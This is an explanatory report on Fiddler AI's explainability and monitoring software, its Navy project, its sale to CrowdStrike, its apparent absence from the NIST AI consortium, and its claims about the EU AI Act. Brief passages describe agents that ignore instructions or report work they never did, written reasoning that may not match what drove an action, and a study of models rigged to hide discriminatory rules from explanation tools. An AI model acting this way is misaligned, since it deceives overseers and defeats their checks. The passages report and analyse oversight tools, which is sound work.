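# Fiddler AI on AI regulation and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium

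## What does Fiddler sell, and why do its customers buy it?

Fiddler AI is a software company in Palo Alto, California. Its co-founders include Krishna Gade, the chief executive, and Amit Paka, the chief operating officer. The company sells tools that show organisations which inputs drove an AI system's output, whether its accuracy is slipping, and what steps an automated agent took to reach an answer. Fiddler calls these tools "AI observability". The company also comments often on AI law in Europe and the United States, and presents its product as a way to comply. How much weight those comments deserve depends partly on how much of its business comes from customers' legal duties rather than from practical needs, such as dealing with a model that has stopped working properly.

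Fiddler's product has changed with the industry. The company started with predictive models, which take in facts and return a score or a category, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether an object on the seabed is dangerous. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that backs technology for US intelligence agencies, first invested in Fiddler in 2019. Its managing partner A.J. Bertone said, in a statement Fiddler published later, that the firm invested because it believed government would need explainability and transparency to adopt AI responsibly. By December 2024, when Fiddler announced a new round of funding, the focus was mostly on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. By late 2026 it was on agents, which are language models that can look things up, call other software and act in a company's systems with little supervision. Fiddler still sells the older functions,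 and they are the easiest way to see how its tools work.

### A refused loan

In an invented example, a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will default, and refuses anyone above 15%. The model adds up the effects of three inputs in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment. An applicant who is average on all three inputs has a total of −3.0, or about a 5% chance of default. Another applicant's total is −1.3, or about 21%, so the bank refuses the loan.

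Explainability is the set of methods that show which inputs led to that output, and how strongly. Here the explanation is a short table.

| Input | Average applicant | This applicant | Effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 30% | 55% | +1.0 |
| Missed payments in two years | 0.5 | 2 | +0.9 |
| Annual income | $60,000 | $70,000 | −0.2 |

The effects sum to +1.7, the gap between −3.0 and −1.3. The bank can tell the applicant that it rejected the application because of debts and missed payments, and that income helped slightly. If either the debts or the missed payments had been at the average level, the estimate would have dropped to 10% or below, and the bank would have made the loan.

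Real credit models have many more inputs, and the inputs interact, so you can't read off a single weight for each one. A common solution is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. The software starts from a baseline, adds the applicant's actual inputs one at a time, measures how much the prediction changes at each step, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. Three inputs can be added in six orders, but twenty can be added in more than two quintillion, so in practice the software samples the orders or uses a shortcut.

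An explanation of this kind describes only the model. The bank cannot learn from it whether missed payments really make default more likely, or whether the rule is fair. If postcode is a proxy for race, the table will list "postcode" like any other input, and a person has to notice the connection to race.

Model monitoring deals with a slower problem called drift, in which new data comes to differ from the data a model was trained on. The bank trained its model on past applicants, and after a rise in interest rates, new applicants may look different. This can make the model less accurate even though the model itself hasn't changed. The bank can't simply wait and count the model's errors, because a borrower may take a year or more to default. Monitoring software therefore compares new applicants with the training data and raises an alert when the two diverge.

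One standard measure is the population stability index. The bank sorts applicants into bands and, for each band, takes the new share minus the old share, multiplies it by the natural logarithm of the new share over the old, and adds up the results:

PSI = Σ (new − old) × ln(new / old)

Suppose that 30% of applicants in the training data spent less than a fifth of their income on debt, 50% spent between one and two fifths, and 20% spent more. This month the shares are 15%, 40% and 45%. The index is 0.33, and credit analysts usually treat anything above 0.25 as a major shift. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has got worse, because it may score heavily indebted people perfectly well. The bank needs repayment data to find out.

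The last piece is the audit log, which records each decision's inputs, model version, output and explanation. If the applicant complains eight months later, the bank can look up what happened instead of reconstructing it from a model it may have since replaced.

### What changes with an agent

If the bank replaces its scoring model with an agent that fetches payslips, queries a credit bureau, checks the lending policy and drafts the letter, the record gets much longer. The chipmaker AMD, which announced a collaboration with Fiddler on 16 November 2026, said that one request to a business agent can involve hundreds of operations, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026). Fiddler's current product, the AI Control Plane, sorts the records by application and session, then by agent, and then into traces and spans. A trace covers one request,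 and a span is one step within it. If the bank's agent consulted last year's lending policy, every server would look healthy and the letter would read well, but the mistake would appear in the span for that step.

Before an agent launches, developers can also use Fiddler's software to try different models and settings and find the combination with the least risk (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). After launch, filters that Fiddler calls guardrails check the text going into and out of the agent for attempts to talk the model out of its rules, hostile instructions slipped into its input, and leaks of personal or health data. The filters run on Fiddler's own models, called Centor, and the company says they add less than 80 milliseconds to each request.

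This last part is closer to security than to explanation, because a filter can block a malicious prompt even if no one understands the model behind it.

### The Navy's mine-detection models

The US Navy is the customer with the most publicly available detail, although nearly all of it comes from Fiddler. A Navy programme office, PMS 408, handles the disposal of underwater explosives and sends out unmanned vehicles to look for them. Image-recognition models then classify what the vehicles find. According to Fiddler's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*, the models' outputs drifted over time while adversaries kept introducing new technology, and under the old process, finding out what needed fixing and releasing an update took a lot of work.

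On 31 May 2022 the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, advertised for tools to retrain the models quickly. They chose Fiddler as one of several suppliers for what became Project AMMO, short for Automated Machine Learning for Mine Countermeasures Operations. Fiddler installed its software on Amazon's cloud for US government work, where it went through three phases of acceptance tests covering its functions, security and automated deployment.

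In the project, the software looked for drift in images, as the bank did with loan applicants. Seabed images can't be grouped by debt as applicants can, so the software uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes from each image. Similar images get similar numbers. When the embeddings from a new mission start to differ from those in training, the software flags drift. Developers can then view the embeddings on a flat map, drawn with a technique called UMAP, and see which group of images is new. A change of sensor or an unfamiliar stretch of seabed could produce such a group.

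For single images, the software lays colours over the picture: blue where a region counted towards the model's answer, red where it counted against. The sample that Fiddler prints is a good one, because the model gets it wrong. The raw scores are 2.07 for "ship", 0.93 for "plane" and −1.45 for "seafloor", and the object is a plane. Put through the usual conversion, that is about a 74% probability for the wrong answer and 24% for the right one. A developer looking at the blue patches can see which parts of the image misled the model, and what kind of pictures to add before retraining. (None of the three categories is a mine, so this is presumably a demonstration and not operational data.)

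Fiddler reports a 97% cut in the time needed to update the models, from six months to a few days, in what it describes as a live demonstration of the prototype. The numbers are consistent, since 3% of six months is between five and six days. But the 97% figure is for the complete set of tools, much of which other companies built. Domino Data Lab supplied a platform for developing and deploying models, and Latent AI supplied software for optimising them to run in the field. Fiddler says it "contributed". The figure also measures only speed. Fiddler gives no figure for how many more mines the updated models found, or how many fewer rocks they mistook for mines.

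There are better signs that the Navy was satisfied. The Defense Innovation Unit gave Fiddler a "Success Memo" for completing the prototype, and the project went into production with the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific. Fiddler later announced that it had been "selected" for a Pentagon programme to field new technology faster, and reported a contract worth $16.5 million. The contract went to Domino as the prime vendor. Fiddler is a partner in it and has not disclosed its share. The Pentagon's AI office also listed Fiddler's platform as "awardable" on its online marketplace, a status that speeds up a purchase but does not mean one has been made.

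### Do customers buy it because of the law?

The Navy said it bought the tools because its models went out of date faster than it could fix them. When announcing the Success Memo, Fiddler later added that its platform also helps federal teams meet the transparency requirements of President Biden's executive order on AI. The order cannot explain why the Navy wanted the tools, because Biden signed it in October 2023, seventeen months after the Navy went looking for suppliers.

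Lenders could have a legal reason to buy Fiddler's software. US lenders have had to tell refused applicants why they were refused since the 1970s, and the EU AI Act classifies credit scoring as a high-risk use. But most of the people on record linking the product to regulation have something to sell. Fiddler says its funding will help customers meet "AI safety and compliance goals", among other things. George Kurtz, who made the regulatory argument most vividly in November 2026, runs the company that is buying Fiddler. None of these statements comes from a bank or an insurer. A statement from one that it bought the software because a supervisor demanded explanations would be far stronger evidence. The legal motive could still be real, because banks rarely publicize their dealings with supervisors, and a compliance department can want a product without announcing it.

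Managing risk is a broader motive and has slightly better support, again mainly from partners. When the consulting firm Capgemini invested in 2024, it said it would build Fiddler into the platform it uses to deliver AI projects for clients, which makes it closer to a customer than the other investors are. Lucia Sinapi-Thomas of its venture arm cited guardrails, reliable results and "a controlled cost", and did not mention regulation. AMD also emphasized reliability, arguing that an agent can give an answer that contradicts company policy while the ordinary checks on the machinery show nothing wrong. AMD named no customer that was using the combined products.

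### Funding and the sale to CrowdStrike

Capgemini invested in the December 2024 round, which raised $18.6 million and brought Fiddler's Series B, its second main stage of venture funding, to $50 million. Cisco Investments and Samsung Next also joined the round, alongside earlier backers such as Insight Partners and Lightspeed.

Less than two years later, on 3 November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike, whose Falcon platform protects corporate computers and networks, announced deals to buy Fiddler and Dreadnode, a start-up that tests AI systems by attacking them. CrowdStrike did not disclose the terms, but the Wall Street Journal put the total at $495 million. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) gives the newspaper's split as $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode. CrowdStrike expects to pay mostly in cash, with some stock that it will hand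 over in stages.

CrowdStrike (2026) says the deal is meant to let businesses see what every agent did, understand why it acted and prove that it kept to its task. The security problem is fairly new. Conventional tools are designed to detect intruders and faults in code that behaves predictably, but an agent with a valid login and approved tools may still ignore its instructions or report work it never did. Otto points out that traditional testing does not cover this kind of behavior. CrowdStrike plans to sell Fiddler's software as Falcon Observe, alongside a separate "kill switch" that lets a person stop an agent.

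Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, calls Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent". *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026) reports that he said in his Barcelona keynote that shrugging and blaming the model would not satisfy a regulator or a board, and that the software would show what an agent did "and more importantly, why". Showing what an agent did is much easier than showing why. In the loan example, the effects add up to the model's output. An agent's trace, by contrast, contains the steps it took and perhaps the reasoning that the language model wrote out along the way, and that text need not match the computation that produced the action. A regulator would therefore get a useful record of what the agent did, but the explanation of why might be plausible and wrong.

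The sale had not closed by 17 November 2026, when EconoTimes described it as a proposed acquisition subject to customary conditions. CrowdStrike expects to complete it in the fiscal quarter ending 31 January 2027.

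## Did Fiddler join the US AI Safety Institute Consortium or take part in other policy processes?

No public document shows that Fiddler has ever belonged to the government research group that began as the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. CrowdStrike, which is buying Fiddler, is a member. In the consortium, companies, universities and advocacy groups work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, on ways to test AI systems. Fiddler would have been a plausible member because explainability is one of the subjects on which NIST asked for help.

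### How organisations joined

NIST called for consortium members on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI and one day after the US government announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit in Britain. The order had given NIST tasks including guidance on testing AI and labelling AI-generated content, and NIST (2023) said it would rely heavily on outside organisations for this work.

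Applicants first sent a letter of interest. NIST's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), asked them to state the role they wanted, the expertise they would bring, and the products, data or services they would use. NIST would pick from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Each organisation it picked then signed a cooperative research and development agreement, the usual contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Large companies got no special version of the agreement. Tabassi and Taylor, in *A USAISI Workshop*, told prospective members that "everyone signs the same one".

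NIST had received more than 600 letters by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The consortium launched on 8 February with more than 200 members, so most applicants were not in the first group. It is unclear whether Fiddler sent a letter. NIST kept adding members after the launch. Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, put the total at more than 280 in June. It had passed 290 by December, when the consortium was closed to new members.

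The members worked in groups. At the November 2023 workshop NIST proposed four, and the one on evaluating AI capabilities was to cover monitoring after deployment, which is Fiddler's main business. By June 2024 there were five groups:

- risk management for generative AI
- synthetic content, meaning text, images and sound made by AI
- capability evaluations
- red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
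- safety and security

Consortium members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes the projects they presented. One was a template organisations could use to report voluntarily on how they manage the risks of generative AI. Others dealt with testing whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and with safeguards against deliberate misuse.

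### What membership means

Each member of the consortium has promised to contribute work. The consortium does not certify products, and NIST warned applicants in 2023 that it might not use the products they offered.

NIST has since become much stricter about what members can say. Under the 2026 version of the agreement, members can publish only one set statement about the consortium, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. The statement includes the words "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium" and adds that NIST does not endorse them. Members can also reshare NIST's announcements, but they have to send NIST drafts of opinion articles before publishing them.

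If a bank choosing monitoring software found the seller on the member list, it would learn only that the seller had applied, passed NIST's screening and signed a contract. Membership doesn't show whether the software works or satisfies any law.

Membership could still bring influence, since a company that helps write a testing standard can push for it to cover what its own product measures. It is hard to tell how much this happened. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* said that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. This is slightly overstated, because NIST did post a summary of the December 2024 meeting, but the summary names none of the members who did the work. Even if Fiddler had joined, there might be no public record of what it contributed.

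### New names and new aims

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name too on 29 May 2026, making it the NIST AI Consortium. The group would continue some of its earlier work, but would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would also promote the use of American AI. NIST announced six task groups:

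- One drafts standards for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its purpose. The drafts then go to private standards bodies.
- One develops tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for use in an existing NIST programme.
- One identifies the gaps and open questions in the science of evaluating AI.
- One works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on flaws in language models such as faulty reasoning and leaks of sensitive information.
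- One writes templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests.
- The last, on chemical and biological security, restarts a group from the old consortium.

None of the six is specifically about monitoring AI after deployment, although the groups on testing and documentation come close to what Fiddler sells.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By November NIST was calling the former safety institute CAISSI, the abbreviation used in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). On its joining page, the consortium now asks for expertise in "Super Intelligence Explainability and Interpretability", which is a new name for AI explainability and interpretability.

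NIST also changed the list of expertise it wants on that page. In 2023 the list included AI safety, fairness, red-teaming, "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI". By October 2026 NIST had removed all five and added security vulnerabilities. Explainability, Fiddler's speciality, is on both versions, so it would still qualify if Fiddler applied today. NIST has set no deadline for letters.

The 2026 change most relevant to whether Fiddler was ever a member was that existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new terms, though they did not have to reapply. NIST sent drafts of the amendment to every original member whose agreement was still active, and expected the work to resume in earnest in August.

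### The two member lists

Fiddler is not on NIST's first list of consortium members or on the current one. NIST published the first list, with about 225 names, on 7 February 2024. The current list, which NIST updated on 20 October 2026, has about 190. The table compares Fiddler with some companies that work with it, compete with it or sell related software.

| Company | February 2024 | October 2026 |
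|---|---|---|
| Fiddler | No | No |
| CrowdStrike, which is buying Fiddler | Yes | Yes |
| Credo AI, which sells AI governance software | Yes | Yes |
| AMD, Fiddler's partner on monitoring agents | Yes | No |
| Domino Data Lab, Fiddler's partner on the Navy project | No | Yes |
| LatticeFlow AI, which sells tools for assessing AI | No | Yes |

The two lists are too far apart to rule out a membership in between. A company that joined in the spring of 2024 and did not sign the amendment in 2026 would probably appear on neither. At least one company did join that spring. LatticeFlow AI (2024) announced in April that it had joined and would work on capability evaluations. AMD was a member at the start and is now missing from the list, though NIST does not say whether it declined the amendment, left earlier or hasn't finished the paperwork.

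At least ten or so consortium members appear on neither the February 2024 list nor the October 2026 list, and there may be many more. The consortium had more than 290 members in December 2024, at least 65 more than on the first list. Only about 55 names on the October 2026 list are new since the first, and some of those organisations may have joined in 2026. A list from late 2024 would mostly settle whether Fiddler joined, but none has turned up.

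The first list, from February 2024, may have been incomplete when NIST published it. Holistic AI, another seller of AI governance software, announced that NIST had selected it as an "inaugural member", but the company appears only on the later list. NIST may have accepted the company but not yet added its name, or the company may have used "inaugural" loosely.

The best evidence against a brief membership is that no announcement of one from Fiddler or Gade has turned up. In 2024, before NIST restricted what members could say, companies much like Fiddler publicised joining. Fiddler publicises smaller things, such as its "awardable" status on the Pentagon's marketplace, so it would be odd for it not to mention joining a White House-backed safety consortium. Fiddler most likely never joined, but this is an inference from the lack of an announcement, and a single press release or archived list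 could disprove it.

Once its sale to CrowdStrike closes, Fiddler will be part of a company that has been a consortium member since the beginning. This will not make Fiddler a founding member or automatically bring its engineers into the task groups. NIST requires each organisation to name in its agreement everyone who takes part, including anyone who helps only informally or briefly, so CrowdStrike would have to add Fiddler's engineers.

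### The OpenPolicy route

A company could also take part without signing its own agreement. HiddenLayer, which protects AI models from attack, is on neither member list, but on the day of the launch it announced that it was participating "via the OpenPolicy AI Coalition" (HiddenLayer, 2024). OpenPolicy, a company that helps smaller technology firms deal with policymakers, was itself a member and brought a coalition of AI companies with it.

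Lasso Security, an Israeli company that protects language models, took the same route. The headline of its announcement refers to a partnership with OpenPolicy, but in the text its chief executive, Elad Schulman, mentions "our collaboration with the National Institute of Standards and Technology". A reader who saw only that quotation could easily assume that Lasso had joined directly.

No source names Fiddler as a member of the coalition. The HiddenLayer and Lasso announcements mention other members without naming them. The best clue to their identity is the comments OpenPolicy (2024) sent to NIST six days before the launch, in response to questions about carrying out the executive order. OpenPolicy recommended that agencies monitor their models for drift, check them for bias and use automated tools to show that they comply with the rules. These recommendations would all suit Fiddler's business,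 but the document's diagrams come from Lasso, HiddenLayer and Cranium AI, and it never mentions Fiddler. The omission is weak evidence that Fiddler was not a member, since OpenPolicy had no reason to credit every company it represented, and Fiddler could have joined later.

Indirect participation through OpenPolicy is probably more restricted now. OpenPolicy is still a member, but it must also name every participant, so an employee of a coalition company would presumably have to be named in its agreement before joining a task group.

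### The Commerce Department's inquiry on accountability

Fiddler could also have given the government its views in writing, which requires neither selection nor a contract. It had a good opportunity in April 2023, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, published its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023). The agency asked for opinions on how to hold AI systems to account, whether through regulation, self-regulation or other measures. The subject is close to Fiddler's own sales pitch, and many organisations replied. Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023) gives the total as roughly 1,447.

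A web search turns up no comment from Fiddler. This is weaker evidence than its absence from the member lists, because search engines can easily miss comments. Only a check of the public docket on Regulations.gov could confirm that Fiddler didn't submit one. A comment would show what Fiddler wanted the government to do, but not that the government had listened, since anyone could send one.

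## What has Fiddler said about the EU AI Act, and is it right?

Since 2021 Fiddler has told companies that the EU AI Act will make them explain and monitor their AI systems, and that its software helps with both. Fiddler is largely right about monitoring and record keeping, although software can do only part of each job. It overstated the rule on explanation, because the Act doesn't require anyone to use explainability methods. The deadline in its later post is also out of date, because the main duties for uses such as lending and hiring now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026.

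### What Fiddler and its founders said

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021, and Fiddler responded with a post titled *EU Mandates Explainability and Monitoring in Proposed GDPR of AI*. (The GDPR is the EU's data protection law.) Fiddler called transparency, monitoring and record keeping critical topics for high-risk systems, and advised companies to get tools for each. The headline was firmer than the post, where Fiddler warned that the proposal would probably change several times before it passed.

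Amit Paka went further in a video interview that June. He said the proposal was "mandating explainability" and monitoring for high-risk systems, and "those are the ones that are solved by Fiddler" (SiliconANGLE, *Fiddler Labs opens AI ‘black box’ to solve bias problem*, 2021). Fiddler sponsored the segment, though SiliconANGLE says sponsors have no editorial control.

Krishna Gade talked about banks in the same interview. A bank has to explain a new credit model to its own risk team before using it, and Gade said Fiddler helps write and store the reports for this. SiliconANGLE quotes nothing from him about the Act. The two blog posts are company statements, so their claims aren't necessarily his.

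In its later post, published after the Act became law, Fiddler offers "a pathway" to compliance and matches a product feature to each of its three topics from 2021: explainability tools for transparency, dashboards and alerts for monitoring, and stored logs for an audit trail. Fiddler is more careful about explanation than before, saying only that it can "help meet" the requirements. It makes bolder claims about monitoring, saying that its tools help address "all AI risks" and referring to "ensuring AI compliance", which no monitoring product can do alone.

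### Risk levels, duties and fines

The Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable:** nine banned practices, including social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work.
- **High:** uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as credit scoring and sorting job applications. These carry the heaviest duties.
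- **Transparency:** chatbots, deepfakes and similar systems, whose makers or users have to tell people that they are dealing with AI.
- **Minimal:** everything else, with no specific duties.

When the European Commission drafted the law, it expected about 85% of AI systems to fall into the last group, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes lending and hiring, or because it is part of a product that already has its own safety law, such as a medical device. Fiddler summarises all this fairly well, but self-driving cars are a poor example for its pitch because, although they can count as high-risk, the Act leaves nearly all the detailed duties for them to separate vehicle laws.

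The duties fall on providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed for them, and deployers, the companies that use it. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, explain that the law is aimed mostly at providers. They also point to a possible loophole that lets a provider decide its system isn't high-risk if the system plays only a minor part in a human decision. A credit-scoring model normally doesn't qualify, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

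A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer. As a provider it has to manage risks, check its data, document the system and test its accuracy, among other things. If the bank buys the model instead, the seller has to do most of that work.

Fiddler warns readers of fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover and makes clear that this is the maximum for banned practices. It doesn't mention the lower maximum for breaking the high-risk rules, which is 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher for a large company. The lower maximum would apply to a bank with poor monitoring. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the full text of the Act with the latest changes.

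Fiddler doesn't mention that it might also have a duty of its own. A company whose tools form part of a high-risk system, or are used in it, must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access it will supply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added breaches of this rule to the offences that can be fined. It is debatable whether monitoring software that runs alongside a credit model is "used or integrated in" it.

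### Does the Act require explainability?

The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out the transparency rule for high-risk systems. Providers must make these systems clear enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

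A provider could meet this rule without Fiddler's software. If a lender's model has five inputs and a published weight for each, a page of clear instructions may be enough.

So the 2021 headline is wrong about the final law. It also overstated the draft, because the Commission's published proposal would have required only that users be able to "interpret" the output. Fiddler's post quotes a more demanding sentence, that users should "understand and control how the AI system outputs are produced", but that sentence is not in the final Article 13.

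Article 14, on human oversight, best supports Fiddler's position. According to the list reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people overseeing a system must be able, among other things, to interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". If a model has hundreds of inputs that affect one another, it's hard to see how a loan officer could do this without some kind of explanation tool. The Act may therefore create a practical need for explainability in complex models, even though it doesn't require a particular method.

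Article 86 gives refused applicants their own right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part AI played in a decision and of the decision's main elements (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). As the deployer, the bank owes this explanation even if another company built the model.

A table of inputs like the one for the refused loan gives part of the answer. But the applicant should also learn whether a person reviewed the case, whether that person could overrule the score, and what else the bank considered. The explanation software won't have that information unless the bank records it. BEUC, the European consumer group, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people must learn enough to challenge a decision effectively.

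For lenders, the GDPR is probably a better reason to buy explanation software than the Act. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes two rulings by the EU's top court. In 2023 the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the score determines the outcome. In 2025 it confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and that trade secrets don't automatically defeat it. The court also suggested that a company could show how different personal data would have changed the result, which explanation software can calculate, as in the loan example. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an analysis arguing that Article 86 may add little in practice because the GDPR contains a similar right.

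### Can the explanations mislead?

Most explainability software probes a finished model and produces a simpler account of what the model did. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that such an account can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful account would be as complicated as the model. She wants high-stakes decisions to rely on models simple enough for people to read directly.

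In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how someone could exploit the gap. Two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, test a model on artificial inputs, which often look unlike any real person's data. The researchers built models that discriminated by race or sex when they scored real people but used harmless rules when they detected the artificial inputs. The tools then reported the harmless rules.

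An honest explanation can also mislead, because someone has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. In the loan example, the comparison with an average applicant made debts the biggest reason for refusal (+1.0), just ahead of missed payments (+0.9). Suppose the bank instead compares the same person with applicants it only just approved, who on average spend 50% of their income on debt, have missed 0.8 payments and earn $60,000. If each effect grows in proportion to its input, debts now count for only +0.2 and missed payments for +0.7. Both calculations are correct, but an applicant who saw only the first might pay off debts when the missed payments mattered more.

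Defenders of these tools reply that the tools still help developers find faults. A developer checking their own model has no reason to cheat, and can test whatever the explanation suggests. With the Navy's mislabelled plane, for example, a developer can retrain the model and see whether the mistake goes away, losing only a little time if the explanation was wrong.

Sebastian Bordt and colleagues made much the same distinction in 2022. They concluded that after-the-fact explanations don't achieve the purpose of transparency laws when the company giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. An applicant refused by a bank is in that position, and usually can't rerun the model to check the explanation. Fiddler's explanations are therefore more convincing as a tool for engineers than as proof that a bank has met its duty under Article 86.

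The problem is worse for large language models, and Fiddler admits in the later post that explaining them is "still an unsolved research problem". It offers two substitutes. One is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, but this has the same weakness as the reasoning in an agent's trace. The other is a score for hallucinations, or statements the model has made up, which helps a company catch false answers but doesn't show why the model gave them.

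This seriously limits the sales pitch, because Fiddler's business now focuses on agents and Article 86 covers language models too. A bank that lets an agent refuse loans will have to give applicants the same explanation as a bank that uses a simple scoring model.

### Monitoring and human oversight

Fiddler's description matches the law most closely on monitoring. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, and use the data to check that the system still complies. Drift alerts and error tracking do much of this monitoring.

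But the provider also needs a written plan, information from the companies using its system, and someone to decide what an alert means. The alert in the loan example couldn't show whether the model had become unfair to anyone, or whether the bank should stop using it. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, so for now neither Fiddler nor its customers can check the product against an official template.

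Deployers have to monitor too, by following the provider's instructions and reporting serious problems. A bank that uses a high-risk system counts as having met this monitoring duty if it follows the existing EU rules on how banks govern themselves, so it may not need to buy anything new.

Fiddler calls this part of its pitch "Monitoring with Human in the Loop", but it mostly describes dashboards and alerts for technical teams. Article 14 also covers the people who act on individual outputs, who must understand the system's limits, watch for faults, and be able to ignore its output or stop it. The deployer must give this job to people with suitable training and authority. Fiddler's alerts could help them notice a fault, but a loan officer who has three minutes per application and whose manager dislikes exceptions will probably still accept the score.

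Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address two possible causes of the bias, the design of systems and the setting in which people use them. A neat explanation beside each score might worsen the bias if it makes wrong scores more convincing.

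### Record keeping

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically, so that people can later identify risks and monitor how it worked. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Fiddler's audit trail fits this duty well, although plenty of ordinary logging software could also meet it.

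In the later post, Fiddler recommends more logging than the Act requires. It advises companies to log every output so that they can replay and explain it. The Act requires records of relevant events and sets a more detailed minimum only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data.

There is still a good case for fuller records. In 2021 Fiddler said that companies could keep just a sample of predictions, but a sample doesn't help an applicant whose case isn't in it. The six-month minimum may also be too short, since a bank that kept logs no longer than that would have deleted the relevant one by the time an applicant complained eight months later. But fuller records contain more personal data, and the GDPR limits how long a company may keep it.

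### The deadline that moved

In April 2026 Fiddler's post still gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, and Fiddler told European companies to comply by then. That date was then correct for high-risk uses such as lending and hiring, although the first bans had applied since February 2025. The EU later amended the Act, and the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: many countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management,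 only in October 2026.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, and a duty to promote staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for companies that make general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and similar systems; enforcement of the rules already in force |
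| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material; older content generators must mark their output |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as lending and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Everything except the last two rows now applies. Those two rows contain most of the duties in Fiddler's pitch.

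Articles 72 (monitoring by providers) and 86 (the right to an explanation) have applied on paper since August 2026. The amendment postponed only the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and sets out the main duties for them, and these articles are in a different chapter. But both depend on a system being "high-risk", and the rules for deciding that don't apply yet. The Commission's list of what authorities can now enforce includes neither article. A refused applicant would probably struggle to use Article 86 today, though a court could decide otherwise.

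Some systems may be exempt for much longer. If a high-risk system is on the market before its new start date, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank could launch a credit model in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and avoid the high-risk duties indefinitely. This could be awkward for Fiddler, because the usual response to a drift alert is to retrain the model. It is unclear whether routine retraining would count as a significant change, so a cautious bank might avoid it.

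The delay is a stronger reason to postpone buying than to decide against it. In *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, Steptoe urges companies to keep preparing, as you would expect from a law firm that advises on compliance. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels has only gained time. They disagree about whether the duties are a good idea, but both expect companies to face them eventually.

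A company that wanted Fiddler's software only for the August 2026 deadline can now wait sixteen months, and may reasonably wonder whether the EU will postpone the rules again. A lender that needs to catch drift or answer GDPR requests still has the same reasons to buy. If CrowdStrike completes its purchase on schedule, it will own Fiddler for about ten months before the Act's main duties for lenders begin.

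## What has Fiddler said about US rules and accountability for AI?

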